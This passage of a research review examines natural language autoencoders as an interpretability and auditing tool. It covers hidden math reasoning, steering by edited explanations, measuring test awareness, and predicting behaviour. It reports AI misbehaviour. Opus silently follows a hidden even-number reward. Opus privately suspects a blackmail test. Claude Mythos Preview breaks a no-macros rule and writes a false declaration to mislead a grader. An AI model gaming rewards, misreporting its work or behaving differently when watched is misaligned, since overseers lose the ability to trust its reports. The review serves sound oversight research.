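The post also reports that replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.22, whereas changing the topic and style lowered it by only 0.07. This seems to conflict with Dingeto's finding that most specific claims make no difference to the reconstruction. However, Dingeto changed one claim at a time, so the reconstructor could still use the others. The replaced quotations probably also included the last words of the text, which strongly affect the score.

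Lek and colleagues point out that any reward for agreement with the text pulls explanations towards what the text says and away from what can be learned only from the activations. This is a drawback because an auditor already has the text.

### Unspoken reasoning in mathematics

Language models can solve some problems without writing out any steps, and an auditor would like to see the steps they take internally. A test posted on the Alignment Forum used about 900 competition problems to check whether three of Anthropic's released NLAs reveal these steps. It resembles the MATH test but has stricter grading. The target model had to answer immediately, and the NLA read the activation from just before the answer. The table shows the results for Gemma-3-27B on the 123 easiest problems.

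| What the explanation contains | When Gemma was right (45 problems) | When Gemma was wrong (78 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's answer, somewhere | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% |
| At least a hint of how it got there | 76% | 14% |
| Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% |

In one of the best cases, the problem was to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The explanation included the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Results for Llama-3.3-70B were similar, but the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was nearly useless.

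The gap between the columns is a bad sign because auditors most need to know why a model went wrong, and the explanations were almost no help in those cases. The gap is also consistent with the verbalizer guessing the problem and the answer from the activation and then making up reasoning to connect them, since plausible steps are much easier to invent for a right answer than for a wrong one.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented explanations from the problem alone, without any activation. A single invented explanation usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten was as good. Choosing the best of ten does use the activation, because the choice is based on reconstruction error, so the result isn't quite a blind guess. Still, ten guesses are not many, and the result means the reconstruction score can't rule out invented reasoning.

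The NLAs also reconstructed these activations badly. For Qwen, the average direction over all the problems was closer to the true activations than the NLA's reconstructions were, so the NLA's FVE on this set was below zero. The NLA could still have a high FVE on ordinary text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average squared error is 0.10 everywhere. If the variance over all kinds of text is 0.40, the FVE is 0.75. Math problems in a fixed format resemble one another, so the variance among them might be only 0.08, which makes the FVE −0.25. Most of the score on ordinary text comes from distinguishing very different kinds of text, such as recipes and court chronicles, which doesn't help distinguish one math problem from another.

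Part of Qwen's problem was a constant error in one direction. With that error corrected, more than three-quarters of the reconstructions for the 123 easiest problems beat the average. The NLAs still did poorly on finer differences. When the researchers varied the price of a can of soup in a single problem, changing how many cans a dollar could buy, the average beat all three NLAs, although Gemma's captured some of the difference.

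Even a good explanation may describe reasoning the model didn't use. When asked how many diagonals an octagon has, Gemma answered 20, and the explanation cited the correct general formula, n(n − 3)/2, which gives 20 when n is 8. In explanations of activations from successive layers, the formula appeared one layer before the answer, which is weak evidence that Gemma applied it. But Gemma may instead have memorized the answer and recalled the formula alongside it, and the explanation could read the same either way.

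## Testing activation explanations by changing the model's state

Researchers would have to change the activation and rerun the model to find out whether Gemma applied the formula for an octagon's diagonals or only recalled the answer. Suppose they changed the activation to represent n(n − 1)/2, which counts an octagon's sides as well as its diagonals. Gemma's answer should change from 20 to 28 if it was applying the formula, and stay at 20 if it had memorized the answer.

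Any claim about an activation's role implies a prediction about how the model would behave if the activation were different. Round-trip scores and checks against the input cannot disprove that prediction, because they do not involve anything the model does after the activation. An intervention can disprove it, because its result depends on the target model's behavior, which NLA training never uses.

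### Editing an explanation and steering with the difference

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to push its behavior in some direction. With an NLA, researchers can build the vector by editing text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the explanation of an activation h, change some of its words, and run the reconstructor on both versions. The difference between the two reconstructions is

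Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

and they replace h with

h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Dividing Δ by its length leaves only its direction, and α sets the length of the added vector relative to that of the activation h. If h has length 100 and α is 0.5, the added vector has length 50.

Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to h keeps the information that the explanation left out, and any error the reconstructions share cancels out. Replacing h with the edited reconstruction, rescaled to the length of h, would be simpler but would discard that information.

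The first test used a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, then used the edited version to steer the model at the line break only. In one case the second line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

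Steering succeeded about half the time. When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either word, and some were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Direct replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the model's rhyme planning. A failed intervention is weak evidence against an explanation, because the plan may have most of its effect at another layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may have rebuilt it inaccurately.

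A successful intervention supports only the words that changed between the two versions of the explanation. The same explanation mentioned a header, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt. Because the header was in both versions, its contribution would mostly have cancelled, so the experiment could not show that it was invented.

### From reward to penalty

Another weakness of the rhyme test is that the edited explanation contains the word "mouse", so the vector may make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme.

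Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this in a second test. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus always gave an odd number without that line, but with it nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took explanations of the activation at the end of the code and changed "reward" to "penalty", so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized". They averaged the difference vectors from five explanations, added the result to that activation, and repeated the process ten times with new explanations.

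Odd answers were much more common than when the researchers steered with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit did not specify which number to write, so the researchers concluded that the explanation had captured a belief about the situation that the model held before it chose a number. However, changing the size of the reward greatly changed how often Opus gave even numbers, and the behavior does not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

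Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested two opposite edits on Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. Such models often interrupt a solution to check it, starting a new paragraph with "Wait". Vitenko took explanations of activations at paragraph breaks and replaced the last part, which predicts the coming text, with a prediction of either doubt or a continued solution. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt after a single push with α = 0.25.

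| Vector added at the break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a "Wait" paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit had the effect its wording suggested, and the random vector had very little effect. Vitenko kept the changes to the model's state small because larger ones suppressed doubt regardless of the edit's wording.

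Vitenko then averaged the continuation edits from 35 points in one solution into a single vector and added it at paragraph breaks in other problems. On a test of 1,319 school math problems, adding the vector made the model's output 46% shorter and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The NLA's FVE was only 0.30 on reasoning text, compared with 0.63 on web pages and chats, so edited explanations can evidently steer a model usefully even where the round-trip score is poor.

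None of this shows that the original explanation was needed. The reconstructor turns any text into a vector, so two handwritten sentences, one predicting doubt and the other predicting more algebra, might steer the model just as well. In that case, the result would show that the reconstructor maps text about doubt to the right direction, but not that the verbalizer described the activation correctly. Vitenko acknowledges not testing this. There is separate evidence that the verbalizer picks up relevant information, since "Wait" appeared in 44% of explanations just before a paragraph that began with it and in 2% of those before an ordinary paragraph.

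### Explanations that mention a test

Researchers can also change the model's state first and then check whether the explanation changes to match. Bazzani and Mossing added vectors for 58 concepts to Qwen3-8B at layer 12 and checked whether the explanations named them. Their NLA named the concepts more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on.

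This approach is especially useful for finding out whether a model suspects it is being tested, because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. Safety tests are informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the explanations of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

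To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had a grader model read the explanations for those tokens. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one of its 50 explanations referred to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they graded by hand. The team then made three changes that should raise or lower a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

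The first was to compare evaluations with ordinary use. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those ten, no transcript openly mentioned a test. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using its coding tool, the only two that counted as aware were conversations about designing evaluations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) gives rates of 26% for SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

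The researchers also steered the model by adding vectors at every layer. They built these vectors from the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and its activations on a matched prompt without that statement. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness of being tested raised the measured rate of awareness, and steering away lowered it. They also reanalyzed transcripts from an earlier audit, in which auditors had steered away from awareness with increasing strength on nine evaluations. Six had almost no measured awareness before steering. On the other three, the measured rate and open mentions of a test both fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

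Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a chatty message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure moves in the right direction, not that it is calibrated. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. On the blackmail evaluation, the measured rate was lower than the rate of open mentions, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. Even the explanations of tokens right next to an open mention didn't refer to a test.

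The choice of 50 tokens also strongly affects the rate. If each explanation independently has a probability p of referring to a test, the share of transcripts that count as aware is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

A p of 0.6% gives the 26% reported for SWE-bench, and sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise that to about 70%. Real explanations from one transcript are not independent, but the absolute figures still mean little because they depend so heavily on how many tokens are sampled. The grader's errors also matter, since a false alarm on one explanation in a thousand would by itself mark about 5% of transcripts as aware.

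### A belief, or a reaction to artificial prompts

Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal connection, but they think Anthropic's researchers conclude more than the results support. In the reward test, the difference vector carries the content of the edit, so Opus may respond to it as it would to a new line in the prompt stating that even numbers lose points. The altered state that affects the choice could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, and steering would affect all three in the same way.

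They make a similar objection to the claim that the model suspects a test. Evaluation prompts differ from ordinary ones in many ways, including artificial wording and benchmark formatting. A state that represented only artificiality would also be stronger in evaluations and weaker after a realistic rewrite. The chemistry example fits this explanation, because the rewrite removed the lettered answer options and made the question sound like a real request. Steering doesn't rule it out, since a vector built from a statement about testing may also carry associations with artificial prompts.

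Experiments with probes show that this is a serious possibility. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. When another model rewrote ordinary requests as benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. It classified none of the conversational test items as evaluations, so it had learned to recognize the format.

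Devbunova trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. The probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognized every conversational test item, so the activations seem to contain information about more than format. But all the conversational test items came from one collection of dialogues, and the probe may have learned to recognize that collection.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same four kinds of prompt to test how well open models could identify evaluations. They scored the models with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt, where guessing gives 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.64 on a standard set of transcripts but 0.49 on the controlled prompts, where the best model scored only 0.62. However, probes kept an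 AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own answers below chance. Steering changed the models' behavior on three tasks, while random vectors did not. Some models may have an internal signal that persists when prompts are rewritten and affects behavior, even if their answers mostly depend on the prompt's format.

The same four kinds of prompt would also work for testing NLAs. If the explanations report a real suspicion of being tested, they should mention a test whenever the prompt is a test, whatever its format. If they instead reflect how artificial the prompt looks, they should mention a test for any prompt that resembles a benchmark, even one from an ordinary user.

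A model can infer a prompt's purpose only from its text, though, so a state that correlates with purpose might still be tracking a subtler cue. A further experiment could test how the state combines with other information. Researchers could state in half of the prompts that safety testers prefer the model to refuse borderline requests, and in the other half that they prefer it to help. They would then build a direction by editing "this is a test" out of the explanations, and set the activation's component along that direction to its average in ordinary conversations. This would remove content already present in the activation, whereas ordinary steering adds the content of the edit.

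If the state works as a belief about being tested, removing it should make refusals rarer in the first half and more common in the second. Removing a representation of artificial formatting, or a general tendency to be cautious, should have about the same effect in both halves. Because both halves mention testers, the mention alone couldn't explain a difference between them. Such a state would affect behavior as the explanation describes, even if philosophers disagreed about whether to call it a belief.

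### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A correct explanation of why a model did something should help a reader predict what would change that behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether NLA explanations do this for behavior that nobody had planted.

Researchers ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An agent picked out unexpected behavior and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". It misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 responses. Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, only one response in 30 contained the error.

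The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. A strong language model then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use an interpretability tool up to five times, and each use of the NLA gave it explanations for up to 32 tokens. The table shows the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

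| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and the NLA made Gemini's predictions much worse. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B, and changing the number of tokens or tool uses made no real difference. Karvonen and colleagues also had another model search overnight for better ways to use the tools, but it found none.

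The explanations usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior in question, but almost never stated a causal link between them. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behavior, the explanations stated the link for only three (0.6%). Looser clues appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already work out from the transcript.

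The NLA changed Opus's answers mostly by making it more inclined to say that an edit would have no effect. This lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%. In one case, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc" on the streaming site Twitch. The user hadn't named a channel, and Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The explanations described a list of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

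The result seems to conflict with the auditing game, where NLAs helped. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a planted motive appears in explanations as something unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models when the reply is about an omelette. Natural behavior is usually caused by some feature of the prompt that the reader can already see, and it is hard to tell which feature mattered. Activations may not contain that information, or current tools may fail to extract it.

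*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports, from a single setting, that reconstructing activations more accurately does not necessarily reproduce the model's behavior more accurately, so a better round-trip score may not mean a more faithful explanation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly as a source of hypotheses to check by other methods, a less demanding use. Karvonen and colleagues also examined this use. They described four odd behaviors from the original paper to two older Claude models, left out the causes the NLA had suggested, and asked the models to guess them. For every behavior, both models had the right cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the English messages answered in Russian, Opus 4.1 did so in all ten attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may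 have made guessing easier. Still, choosing between hypotheses may be the hard part more often than thinking of them is.

### When there is nothing to check against

Testing a hypothesis by editing prompts is fairly cheap. Each of the investigations behind the 1,294 claims cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, excluding the cost of running the target model. Anyone who can run the target model can test a hypothesis this way, so auditors don't need an NLA to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues barred their predictors from intervening because intervening would have given them the answer, or something close to it.

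An NLA explanation can take about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts. To test one claim by steering, someone must also choose a token and an edit, sample many completions, and run random controls.

Even if auditors can afford to confirm explanations by other methods, Šekrst and Geld argue that this works best where it is needed least. Researchers can confirm a planned rhyme because it appears in the output, and a planted motive because they planted it. But if a production model is hiding an aim, nobody has a record of it, and asking the model doesn't settle the matter because a deceptive model might lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may report honestly even then, since its training rewards a full description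 of the activation. Šekrst and Geld reply that a full description might identify the state perfectly without explaining what it does.

In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it had not. Its written output didn't mention a grader, but the explanations of its activations described the line as a way to mislead one. Auditors could edit the grader out of the explanation, steer the model with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions, and see whether it stopped adding the line. If it did, they would know that something along that direction helped cause the false declaration, but they would still have no independent record of what the model intended.
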